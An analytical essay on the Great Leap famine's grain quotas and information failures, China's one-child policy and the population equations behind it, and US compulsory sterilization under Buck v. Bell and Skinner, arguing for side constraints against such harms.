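Mao and his colleagues knew that the harvest reports were inflated, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, made what he thought was a generous allowance for exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tons. He guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. Expecting a glut, Mao proposed planting less grain, and the area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million people had also left farm work for steelmaking and other industry. The 1959 harvest was 15 percent smaller than 1958's.

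Grain quotas did not adjust when harvests fell. Under a 1956 policy described in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), planners predicted each area's harvest from its past harvests, subtracted what its people would need for food and seed, and based its quota on the remainder. Beijing gave each province a target at the start of the year, the province divided it among its prefectures, and they divided their shares among their counties. Collectors came for the grain in October and November. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the predictions usually relied on figures at least two years old, and exaggerated reports could inflate the predictions. Collectives delivered their quotas even when this left them too little to eat. The state collected 46 million tons of grain in 1957, 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in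 1959, the year output collapsed.

History Today's *Famine Within Reach* notes that the party defined "surplus" grain by what it needed for urban rations and exports, regardless of how much the villages had grown. Grain exports rose from about 2 million tons in 1957 to more than 4 million in 1959, partly to pay for industrial equipment. In 1960, the deadliest year, China exported about 2.7 million tons while its granaries held 16.5 million. Officials had instructions to take grain where transport was cheap, and the historian Anthony Garnaut found that famine mortality was higher near railways and canals.

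### Why the errors went uncorrected

Leaders in Beijing had few ways to check what they were told. The party had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. Friedrich Hayek thought planners could not do without such signals. Newspapers printed record harvests, and there was no free press to report hunger, as Amartya Sen stressed when he compared China with India. Local officials staged leaders' tours of the countryside and controlled the local statistical offices. Xue Muqiao, a former head of the national statistics bureau, recalled advising provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing later asked for them.

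Officials also had a reason to doubt villages that said they had no grain. Farmers and village leaders had often understated their harvests to keep more food, and the government had campaigned against this for years. Starving villages and villages hiding grain would both report a shortage. Party leaders who believed the Leap had raised production tended to assume the grain was hidden, and officials enforced the ban on private stores with sometimes brutal campaigns against hoarding.

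Meng and colleagues point out that fixed quotas had some advantage. A village that owes the same amount whatever it reports gains nothing by lying about this year's harvest, though it has no incentive to report truthfully either.

The defense minister, Peng Dehuai, toured the countryside in the spring of 1959 and criticized the Leap in a letter to Mao at a party conference in Lushan that July. Meng and colleagues write that he complained of excessive procurement and feared a famine. According to Fan and colleagues, he attacked false harvest reports in the letter but did not mention famine. Mao treated the letter as a challenge to his leadership and purged Peng as a "rightist". The purge came about three months before collectors came for the 1959 harvest, so lower quotas could still have saved many of the people who died the following spring.

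After Peng's fall, local officials had even less reason to speak up. When a few had reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find solutions themselves. Within months they replied that the problem was under control, although the hunger had grown worse. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders concealed the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned about Xinyang on October 24, 1960. He then sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to find out what was happening.

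In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and saw the famine. The government cut quotas, sent grain to the countryside and imported 5.8 million tons. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961, even though villages kept less of their own grain on average in 1961 than in any of the previous three years. Some of this decline may have occurred because many of the weakest people had already died, but it still suggests that earlier relief would have saved millions.

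### How many people died

Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, traces the long argument over the death toll. In the early 1980s the government released census results and death rates that it had previously suppressed, and four groups of demographers used them to estimate that 27 to 30 million people had died. One of these demographers, the American Ansley Coale, had estimated 16.5 million in 1981. The Chinese demographer Jiang Zhenghua estimated 17 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng endorsed 36 million in *Tombstone*, his history of the famine, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million. Writers still cite about 30 million most often, according to *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, which compares five famines.

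The estimates differ mainly because the records are poor. Coale showed that official figures left out more than a third of the deaths and a fifth of the births between the censuses of 1953 and 1964, so researchers have to decide how many to add back. They also have to assume a death rate for normal times, and raising it by one per thousand lowers the three-year total by about two million. Some estimates cover more years than others, and the higher estimates draw on internal party investigations and local archives rather than national statistics. None of the estimates includes the 30 to 33 million births that, according to Kasahara and Li, the famine prevented or postponed.

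Sun Jingxian, a retired mathematician whose work official Chinese journals promoted in 2013 and 2014, estimated fewer than 2.5 million famine deaths. He argued that most of the missing people had only dropped out of the household registers when they moved between villages and cities. Garnaut replies that Sun ignored the censuses and fertility surveys and tried to explain a gap between two of the least reliable sets of figures. One of these, the annual population total, seems to have begun as a growth assumption in the economic plan, and officials then adjusted it only as far as the plan allowed. Even a writer sympathetic to Sun's cause noticed that the 1964 census recorded fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census.

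### Why productive provinces suffered more

Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages kept enough grain to provide an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 calories for heavy labor and healthy growth, and only 804 to stay alive. The 804 figure looks too low, since Kasahara and Li found that a county's death rate rose sharply once its average consumption fell below 1,800 calories. But the rural average was above 1,800 too, so for so many people to starve, some places must have had far less food than others.

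To find out which places, Meng and colleagues compared 19 provinces over the years 1953 to 1982. They did not trust the harvest figures from the Leap, so they estimated what each province should have produced. They used data from other years to work out how harvests depended on temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population, and then applied the resulting formula to the Leap years. Their main equation has the form

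log D = α log G + β (F × log G) + controls

where D is the number of deaths in a province in the year after a harvest, G is the estimated harvest, and F is 1 for the harvests of 1958 to 1960 and 0 for all others. The controls include total and urban population, so the equation in effect compares provinces by their grain per head.

In normal years, death rates had little to do with how much grain a province grew (α was close to zero). In the famine years, a province that grew twice as much grain per head as another had about 10 percent more deaths (α + β was 0.14). For the 1959 harvest alone, the difference was about 21 percent. In an ordinary famine, one would expect fewer deaths in places that grow more food, because they have more to eat.

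The sample leaves out Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces, because its death figures for 1958 and 1959 are missing. However, the researchers found the same pattern within provinces when they used the 1990 census to study 511 counties. In counties with warmer springs and better soil for grain, fewer people born during the famine had survived to be counted.

Meng and colleagues explain the pattern with an example. Regions A and B grow grain and a city grows none. Each needs 100 tons to survive. Harvests are normal in four years out of five and 20 percent smaller in the fifth. The government wants everyone to have the same expected consumption, but it must fix its quotas before it knows the harvest.

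| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat, normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat, poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year, the most productive region starves because its harvest falls the most while quotas stay the same. A 20 percent drop reduces its harvest by 50 tons, compared with 34 tons in B. In an earlier version of the paper, Meng and colleagues showed that even a utilitarian planner who had to fix quotas in advance would take too much from the most productive regions when harvests fell everywhere. Expected consumption can be equal across regions while actual consumption in one falls below what people need to live.

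They then estimated how many deaths this mechanism could explain. They approximated the government's prediction for each province by projecting the harvest from two years earlier forward at the province's recent growth rate. Mortality rose when harvests fell well short of these predictions. When predictions were accurate, the model gave about 10.3 deaths per thousand people, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine. Depending on the controls, the shortfalls accounted for 32 to 43 percent of the excess deaths.

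The calculation is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. It uses reconstructed predictions instead of the government's own, and it cannot separate the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by sending relief too late.

### Weather, canteens and radical officials

The government blamed bad weather, while economists have put more weight on its policies. Some argue that peasants worked less once their work no longer earned them anything, that canteens wasted food, or that ambitious provincial leaders collected too much. Others emphasize that the government gave priority to feeding cities. Kasahara and Li compared several causes by estimating how many excess deaths in 1960 would have been avoided if conditions in 1959 had been the same as in 1957.

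| What stays as it was in 1957 | Reduction in excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 60% |
| Agricultural output | 46% |
| Way quotas responded to harvests | 29% |
| Grain exports | 12% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlap. A poor harvest kills more people when the state takes a large share of it, so either a better harvest or a smaller share would have prevented some of the same deaths. The weather made the famine worse but is far from a full explanation of it.

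Political radicalism also contributed to the famine. James Kung and Shuo Chen estimated that, by raising procurement, it accounted for about 16 percent of the deaths. But it does not explain why productive provinces suffered most. Meng and colleagues found that these provinces, if anything, pursued the Leap less zealously and had fewer people eating in canteens. Radicalism may better explain why the harvest fell and why nobody dared to lower the quotas, effects that the comparison between provinces does not measure.

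### What the leaders knew

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what officials knew from what they did with the grain. Beijing decided how much to move out of each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to villages, and after 1958 Beijing had little information about these sales. By 1959 at the latest, provinces with worse famines were selling more grain back. Beijing did not start favoring those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government did not.

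This evidence is stronger for the provinces than for Beijing, because leaders who knew about the famine and accepted it would also have kept taking grain. Fan and colleagues reply that when floods struck Hubei in 1954, Beijing cut the province's procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent in grain. But helping flood victims did not require Mao to admit that his own policy had failed. They also argue that Mao depended on peasant support and had a strong interest in preventing a famine. That is true, but people often avoid learning things even when it is strongly in their interest to know them.

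Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and still pushed for more grain. On March 25, 1959, Mao told party leaders at a closed meeting in Shanghai to collect as much as a third of the available grain, and said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the others could eat their fill. Taken literally, this is a very crude argument from total welfare. Other historians think Mao was speaking figuratively about canceling half of the planned industrial projects so that the rest could be finished.

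The order is also ambiguous, because it could have seemed moderate to someone who believed the harvest figures, though its effect was catastrophic. If the 1958 harvest had really been the 375 million tons that Tan guaranteed, taking a third would have left 250 million tons, more than the country had actually grown.

Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for what came later. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) uses state archives to argue that the Leap's failure was soon obvious and that officials deliberately ignored it. According to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*, many of the documents that Dikötter used are reports by local officials and by investigators whom Beijing sent out too late. These reports show that people in the government knew what was happening, but they don't always show that Mao knew at the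 time.

Missing information best explains why leaders planned for a glut in 1958. After the Lushan conference, provincial officials quietly sold grain back to villages without reporting the hunger there, and fear best explains their silence. The leaders had created much of that fear, so their ignorance does not excuse them. The clearest evidence that anyone accepted the deaths comes from Xinyang, where officials who could see people starving kept them from leaving. The central government also put city residents' food ahead of villagers' lives. When it began responding to the famine in the summer of 1960, it cut city rations but generally kept them above subsistence while villagers starved. No one has worked out how many deaths each cause accounts for, and it may be impossible, because leaders who punish bad news can stay ignorant of deaths they would rather not have to prevent.

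### A rule against taking subsistence food

Planners set grain quotas by subtracting peasants' needs from the predicted harvest, which was supposed to leave peasants enough to eat. When the harvest was smaller than predicted, collectors still took the full quota, and the village bore the whole shortfall.

A side constraint against taking the food people need to survive would have required collectors, on arrival, to weigh the grain in the commune's store, count the people who depended on it and leave enough for them. Collectors would not have needed national statistics, and an inflated report from the previous year would have made no difference. In Meng and colleagues' example, collectors would take 100 tons from region A in a poor year instead of 106. The city would get 128 tons instead of 134, and everyone would have enough to survive.

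Kasahara and Li estimated what would have happened if the fifth of counties with the least food had been exempt from supplying grain for export and the other counties had made up the difference. Excess deaths would have fallen by about 8 percent without any reduction in exports. Cutting exports to their 1957 level would have reduced excess deaths by 12 percent, so exempting the hungriest counties would have achieved about two thirds of that reduction.

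The rule against taking food would have stopped the collectors and the confiscation of food that hungry families had hidden. It wouldn't have prevented the false reports, the loss of farm workers or the decision to plant less grain. It also wouldn't have helped villages whose harvests were too small to feed them even before the state took anything, because it wouldn't have required anyone to send them food.

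Officials would also have had to enforce the rule by turning collectors away. These officials were often the same people who had reported record harvests, and after Lushan, admitting that the grain did not exist could end a career. A collector who believed that a village had hidden its grain could have emptied the communal store and thought he had obeyed the rule. To work, the rule would have had to require collectors to count only grain that someone had found, and allow communes to refuse a quota without being punished.

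After the famine, the government kept its system of fixed quotas but took much less grain. Procurement fell from almost 30 percent of production in 1960 to about 10 percent in 1965, and stayed below 20 percent for the next two decades. Production per head dropped by 5 to 10 percent several times in later years without causing another famine. Ending the Leap's other policies helped, but so did the lower quotas, which let villages survive the mistakes of planners who still could not measure a harvest quickly.

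## China's one-child policy and the population model behind it

About twenty years after the famine, China's leaders set out to plan births as they had planned grain. From 1980 to 2015 they limited most couples to one child, hoping that a smaller population would get richer faster. Few governments have come closer to running a numerical optimizer on a whole population. Song Jian, a missile scientist, chose a target size for China's population a century later and used equations for population change to calculate how many children each woman could have.

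### Steering a population

Song had trained in the Soviet Union and specialized in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, whose backing helped him rise, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). Engineers steer a missile by describing its motion with equations, choosing where it should land and calculating the adjustments that will take it there, and Song applied the same mathematics to people. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who reconstructed the episode partly from insiders' accounts, told Marketplace (2010) that he "treated people like missiles".

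Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2022), in *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*, set out the equation that Song solved by computer. If f(t, a) is the number of women of age a in year t, then

∂f/∂t + ∂f/∂a = −μ(a) f(t, a)

f(t, 0) = η ∫ β(a) f(t, a) da

The first line describes aging and death. People die at a rate μ(a) that depends on their age a, so this year's 30-year-olds are last year's 29-year-olds minus those who died. The second line gives the number of newborn girls. It multiplies the number of women at each age by the birth rate at that age, β(a), adds up the results, and multiplies the total by η, the fraction of births that are girls, normally about 0.48. Men don't appear, because the number of women limits the number of births.

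Song took the death rates and the existing age structure as fixed. The state could hope to change the birth rates, which he summarized in one control variable, the average number of children per woman. This average is the area under the curve β(a).

Small changes in this number compound over generations. If women have three children each, about 1.4 of these are daughters who live to become mothers, so each generation is 1.4 times as large as the last. At that rate, a population would more than triple in a century, or about three and a half generations, and China's would have grown further because so many of its people were young. If women have one child each, each generation is less than half the size of the last.

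*From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) recounts that Song and his colleague Li Guangyuan presented projections for six scenarios at a national symposium in Chengdu in 1979. One of the group's projections assumed three children per woman for a hundred years and reached 4.3 billion people in 2080. China already had nearly a billion people at the time, but the group held that the country's ideal population around 2080 was 700 million or less. Reaching that target would require a birth rate closer to one child per woman than two.

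Neither the forecast nor the target was well supported. Chinese women had gone from almost six children each to fewer than three within the previous decade, and nothing suggested that the number would stay at three for a century. The party announced the policy in an open letter to its members on September 25, 1980, which was much less alarming. According to Dialogue Earth's *Time to drop the one-child policy*, the letter put the current rate at 2.2 children per couple, which implied 1.5 billion people in forty years. Yi Fuxian, a longtime critic of the policy, estimated in the Taipei Times (2023) that the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without any restrictions.

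The target drew on the work of the Club of Rome, which had used computer models in its 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* to warn that the world was running out of resources. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song modified this work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only one. Song also had poor data, because he made his projections before the 1982 census, the first since 1964.

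Liang Zhongtang, a critic who spoke against Song in key meetings, objected that having only one child was unthinkable for many rural families. He proposed a limit of two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated that Liang's plan could have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000.

Song's own equation also allows for gentler policies. Wang, Dessalles and Chou added a minimum wait between births to it and used China's 1981 birth and death rates. With a wait of about 39 months, instead of the natural gap of about two years, the population would eventually have started to shrink, no matter how many children each woman had. Like Song's calculation, theirs assumes that everyone obeys.

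Historians disagree about how much the model mattered. Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child* (2008) describes a handful of aerospace engineers taking over population policy between 1978 and 1980, and China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011) credits his cybernetics with helping to form the policy. But Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, point out that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before it had Song's projections. *Population Governance in the PRC* (Jacka, 2007) reviews a book by the political scientist Tyrene White, who traces the policy to the older idea that the state should plan births as it plans production. Mao complained in 1957 that China had plans for making cloth, tables and steel but none for producing humans.

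Leaders therefore probably had the idea of limiting births before they saw the projections, which gave them a reason to choose a limit of one child over two. Social scientists who favored a softer limit had only qualitative arguments against computer calculations backed by the prestige of the weapons program, and an arbitrary target came to look like a scientific result.

### What the equations left out

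The equation includes the birth rate β(a) as a variable that a planner can set. In the countryside, the birth rate depended on parents who needed children to work the land and, without pensions, to support them in old age. A family that already had a daughter often wanted a son as well, since sons traditionally stayed to care for their parents.

When the state limited births, some of these parents aborted, abandoned or killed girls. Song's equation could not predict this, because it treated η, the share of births that are girls, as a constant. A fall in η would also reduce the number of mothers in every later generation, so a planner who watched only the size of the population would have counted the missing girls as progress. According to a review by Guo and colleagues, when the surviving children grew up, men outnumbered women, parents of sons saved heavily and bought housing to improve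 their sons' chances of marrying, and some men turned to crime to get money to marry.

Song's target left out aging, even though his equation tracked the number of women at every age and he could have read the future number of old people directly from his results. The target was a total, so a population of 700 million met it whether most people were 20 or 70. People aged 65 and over made up 5.6 percent of China's population in 1990 and 15.9 percent in 2025.

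The equation also did not include any means of enforcement. A guidance system can move a missile's fins by sending a signal, but lowering the birth rate required someone to make women have fewer children than they wanted.

### From the target to operations on women

The system for enforcing the one-child policy already existed. In the early 1970s the government started the "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which raised the age of marriage, required gaps of several years between births and limited families to two or three children. Birth-planning workers in each village and workplace recorded women's pregnancies, contraception and even menstrual cycles. Some factories had quotas for births as well as for output, and a woman without an allotment was not supposed to get pregnant even if she had no children yet.

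After 1980 the family planning bureau aimed to bring the national average down to 1.2 children per woman. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes the "shock drives" of 1980 to 1983, in which officials inserted an intrauterine device (IUD) after a woman's first birth, sterilized one member of the couple after the second, and pressed for abortion of a third pregnancy.

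In 1983, the worst year, doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million IUD insertions, according to health ministry figures given by Whyte and colleagues. The total was almost 53 million procedures in a country of about a billion people, up from fewer than 22 million in 1978.

The official figures do not separate the women who wanted these procedures from those who didn't, but other evidence shows that the pressure could be extreme. Steven Mosher, who did fieldwork in rural Guangdong in 1979 and 1980, reported that officials confined dozens of pregnant women to the local headquarters for days or weeks and harangued them until they agreed to abortions. He also recorded abortions in the last three months of pregnancy. As late as 2012, officials forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion at seven months, and photographs of her lying beside the body of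 her fetus caused outrage online.

China penalized couples who had an unauthorized birth. Employers could cut the parents' wages by 10 to 20 percent for 3 to 14 years, and public schools could turn the child away. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, puts the typical fine at two to seven years' income. Vietnam, which introduced a two-child limit in the late 1980s, typically fined violators two to seven months' income.

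Villagers hid pregnancies, bribed local officials and sometimes attacked them. In 1984 the central government partly gave in and let provinces allow rural couples a second child, in many cases only if the first was a girl. Births then rose, and in 1991 the government tightened control by changing officials' incentives. Under the "one-vote veto", a local leader who missed his birth target could lose a promotion or his post, however well the local economy was doing. One study that Guo and colleagues cite attributes nearly half of the fall in fertility during the 1990s to this rule.

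A side constraint against operating on people who refuse would have prohibited the forced sterilizations and abortions, regardless of population predictions for 2080. Officials could still have provided contraception and encouraged later marriage. The benefit lost by obeying this constraint would depend on how many births the coercion prevented and whether preventing them did any good.

### The dispute over 400 million births

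In 2006 Zhang Weiqing, the minister in charge of birth control, announced that the state's programs had prevented 400 million births since 1970. By 2009 officials were crediting the one-child policy with all 400 million, although it had started a decade after 1970. In *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) explain that the ministry needed an impressive figure because the policy's founders had intended it to last only thirty years, the latest census showed that births were already very low, and the ministry's own future was in doubt.

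The number is based on a study that the ministry's predecessor sponsored in the 1990s. The study drew a straight line from China's birth rate in 1950, 37 per thousand, to the rate in 1970, 33.4 per thousand, and extended it to 28.4 in 1998. It attributed the whole gap between this line and the actual birth rate to state action, which gave 338 million prevented births.

Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu (2013) challenged the claim in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, and Wang and Cai later repeated the objections with Whyte. They looked at 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no mandatory limits. The average rate in these countries fell to 22 per thousand by 1998, far below the straight line. They also stressed that at least 70 percent of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy. After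 1980, fertility rebounded and then fluctuated for most of the decade, despite the operations of 1983.

Goodkind replied that the critics had never calculated what their comparison implied. He found that if Chinese fertility had followed the average of the 16 countries, China would have had 520 million more people in 2015, and he attributed 400 million of the difference to the one-child era. Using Vietnam as the comparison, he got 360 million for the whole program since 1970. The numbers are so large because girls who are never born have no children either. By 2012, the children those girls would have had accounted for most of the births averted each year.

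Goodkind argued that so much of the effect came after 1980 because fertility would have risen again without the one-child limit. At least a third of its fall in the 1970s had come from later marriage, and in 1980 the government let people marry younger. The government was also breaking up the collective farms, which made families want more labor and weakened the officials who monitored them. He doubted that prosperity explained the rest of the decline. China's fertility fell to 1.5 births per woman when its income per person was only $2,880, less than a third of Thailand's income per person when Thai fertility reached that level.

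Gietel-Basten and colleagues tried to make the choice of comparison countries less subjective. For each policy, they used an algorithm to find the weighted mix of countries that best matched China beforehand in fertility, income, schooling and several other respects, then compared China with that mix afterwards. They estimated that the policy of the 1970s reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of that decade, and found no statistically significant effect from the one-child policy.

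Goodkind objected in a *Formal comment* (2019) that the analysis uses a new comparison from 1979, starting from China's already reduced fertility, and so never measures the lasting gap between China and countries without birth limits. This is true, but leaders in 1980 were choosing between one child and some version of the existing two-child program, so continuing the existing program is the right comparison for that choice. A more serious weakness is that South Korea makes up 75 percent of the comparison for the second period. It was much richer than China, so its fertility may have fallen faster than China's would have.

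Evidence from the 1990s strongly suggests that the one-child policy had some effect. But the estimate of 400 million averted births assumes that fertility would have rebounded sharply without the policy, which nobody can check.

A smaller population is also only a proxy for better lives. Defenders can point to real gains. Fewer births gave China more workers per dependent during its boom. Only children got more schooling, and women with fewer children found it easier to study and enter professional jobs. However, South Korea, Taiwan and other neighbors reached very low fertility through economic growth and voluntary family planning, which suggests that most of these gains did not require forced operations, though the gains might have come later without them.

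### How long the correction took

Control engineers rely on feedback, measuring a missile's position and adjusting its course. China's planners got their feedback in 1991 and 1992, when a large official survey found fertility of 1.65 and then 1.52 children per woman, well below the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Leaders did not believe the figures, and most experts assumed that parents and officials were hiding births. Many were, but the figures were still roughly accurate.

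For most of the next two decades, the government used a fertility estimate of about 1.8 births per woman and warned that the rate could rebound. The demographer Zhigang Guo argued in 2004 that fertility had fallen below 1.5 by the late 1990s. Most of his colleagues disagreed, but later work based on the 2020 census supported him. Guo and colleagues conclude that the government should have allowed two children around 2000, and that misreading the data delayed the change by more than ten years.

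Another projection then slowed the policy's reversal. A team led by the demographer Zhai Zhenwu predicted that if all couples could have two children from 2012, births would peak at almost 50 million a year. The government instead began in late 2013 by allowing two children to couples in which one partner was an only child. The expected surge didn't come, and the government extended the permission to all couples from 2016. Births rose from 16.5 million in 2015 to only about 18 million in each of the next two years, then fell quickly.

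In 2021 the government began allowing couples to have three children. In 2025 it began paying parents 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three and made the last year of kindergarten free. Parents of more than 25 million children had received the 2026 payment by August, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and health officials promised in September to make childcare cheaper and easier to find.

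These measures have not yet reversed the decline. Births fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 9.02 million in 2023, rose slightly to 9.54 million in 2024, then fell to 7.92 million in 2025, according to the health commission's bulletin, as reported in *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (Global Times, 2026). In 2025, 11.31 million people died. The subsidies began too late to affect that year's births much, so their effect remains uncertain.

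Researchers also disagree about why people want so few children. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the fertility decline since 1980 to economic development, which would mean the coercion achieved little. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people who grew up in one-child families want smaller families. If they are right, the policy reduced the number of children people want, and repealing it could not undo that effect.

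China's population may still fall to Song's target. Scientific American cites a United Nations projection of about 770 million people in 2100, not far above the number his group considered ideal for 2080. The government, which once fined parents for having a second child, now pays parents to have children to help prevent this decline.

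## Compulsory sterilization in the United States and India

Officials in both the United States and India sterilized people against their will for the good of society. Americans could take officials to court and vote leaders out, as could Indians in ordinary times, while the Chinese women whom birth-planning officials forced to have operations could do neither. American officials acted under state laws, with expert boards, hearings and appeals to judges. Indian officials worked to quotas between 1975 and 1977, while the prime minister ruled under emergency powers.

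### Eugenics and Virginia's law

Eugenics was a movement to improve a population's heredity by influencing who had children. Its American supporters worried most about "feeblemindedness", a loose label that doctors applied to people with low intelligence and often to poor women who had children outside marriage. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's 1924 sterilization law. According to the Court, the state's legislators believed that Virginia was supporting many "defective persons" who would be a menace if released, but who could leave safely and earn their own living once sterilized, to their own benefit and society's. The legislators also asserted that heredity played an important part in insanity and "imbecility".

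On this account nobody lost anything that mattered, but the promised benefit to society was doubtful even if the theory of heredity was right. Many eugenicists thought that feeblemindedness was a recessive trait, which appears only in people who inherit a gene for it from both parents. Most copies of such a gene are in healthy carriers, whom the operations would not reach. If q is the gene's frequency and no affected person has children, then after n generations the frequency is

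qₙ = q / (1 + nq)

If a recessive condition affects one person in 100, the frequency of the gene variant that causes it, q, is 0.1. If a state sterilized every affected person for ten generations, or about 250 years, q would fall only to 0.05, and one person in 400 would still be affected. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before the Supreme Court's decision in Buck v. Bell.

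Judges had struck down several earlier sterilization laws. Indiana's highest court rejected one in 1921 because it gave patients no chance to challenge the experts who had selected them. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* notes that a lawyer drafted Virginia's law to improve its chances of surviving judicial review.

Under that law, an institution's superintendent petitioned its board of directors, stating under oath why a patient should have the operation. He had to notify the patient and her guardian of the hearing, and if she had no guardian, he had to ask a court to appoint one. She could attend, and the board had to put all the evidence in writing. If the board ordered the operation, she could appeal to the county court and then to the state's highest court.

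### Holmes's argument

The Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old patient, to test the law. Her mother, Emma, was also a patient, and Carrie had recently given birth to a daughter, Vivian. The board found Carrie "the probable potential parent of socially inadequate offspring" and ordered her sterilization. Her lawyer argued that no legal procedure could justify the operation.

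Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the appeal on May 2, 1927, in an opinion joined by seven other justices, according to the encyclopedia article *Buck v. Bell*. Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons. Holmes thought Buck had plainly received a fair procedure, so he had to decide only whether a state could ever order such an operation.

Holmes argued that since the state may call on its best citizens to die in war, it would be strange if it could not ask "lesser sacrifices" of people who, as he put it, already sapped its strength. He cited *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), which had upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination, wrote that the principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

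Buck's lawyer also objected that the law applied only to people in institutions and not to similar people outside them. Karst (1986), in *Buck v. Bell 274 U.S. 200 (1927)*, recounts that Holmes called equal protection "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments" and held that a law need only do all it can. Holmes added that releasing sterilized patients would make room for others and so bring the state closer to treating everyone alike.

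The argument from war would justify almost any injury, including taking a citizen's kidney, because almost every injury is a smaller sacrifice than death. The comparison with vaccination is also weak. A vaccine protects the person who receives it and the neighbors she might infect within days, but Buck threatened nobody's health. The state permanently took away her ability to have children only because it expected that a child she might have one day would be a burden to others.

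The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty "without due process of law", but it does not mention having children. Holmes treated a hearing as the main thing the amendment guaranteed Buck, and left the legislature to decide the purposes for which the state could operate. It would therefore be slightly inaccurate to say that he recognized her right to have children and then let public welfare outweigh it. A procedural right of this kind determines how officials reach a decision, whereas a side constraint against sterilizing unwilling people would have prevented the board from making that decision at all.

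### What historians found about Carrie Buck

The hearing was also unfair. In the 1980s the legal historian Paul Lombardo traced the records of the case and found that Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on the Colony's board and was an old friend of Aubrey Strode, who had drafted the law and represented the Colony in court. Whitehead called no witnesses for Buck. The eugenicist Harry Laughlin gave written expert testimony against her without having met her.

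Buck's school reports showed ordinary progress, and one teacher had praised her conduct and lessons. A nephew of her foster parents had raped her, and they had her committed after she became pregnant. The evidence about the third "generation" came partly from a social worker, who said that Vivian, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". Vivian later made her school's honor roll, and she died of an illness at eight.

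After the operation, the Colony released Buck to work as a domestic servant. It also sterilized her younger sister, Doris. Doctors told Doris they were removing her appendix, and she learned the truth only around 1980, after she and her husband had tried for years to have children. Virginia's law entitled her to notice and a hearing, but she could not use these rights because nobody told her about them.

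Lombardo's findings make the decision look worse, but also easier to dismiss as a mistake. An honest lawyer could have saved Carrie Buck by proving that she was of normal intelligence, but Holmes's reasoning would still have allowed the state to sterilize a patient who really did have a hereditary disability.

### How far *Skinner* changed the law

Other states copied the wording the Court had approved. Teaching American History counts 31 states with sterilization programs and almost 70,000 people sterilized, about 20,000 of them in California. Sterilizations continued into the 1960s, and North Carolina's program lasted until 1977.

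The Court returned to the subject in *Skinner v. State of Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma law allowed the state to sterilize people convicted three times of certain felonies. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. The law covered theft but exempted embezzlement, so a stranger who took more than $20 from a shop's till three times could be sterilized, while a clerk who took the same money could not.

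Justice William O. Douglas wrote that Oklahoma was depriving people of a basic right, and that judges must apply "strict scrutiny" to the categories in any sterilization law. This was a large change from Holmes, who had asked only whether the legislature had some reason for its law. But the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's law because it treated similar criminals differently. Douglas declined to decide whether sterilization was a cruel punishment or whether Skinner should have had a chance to contest the claim that his criminality was hereditary.

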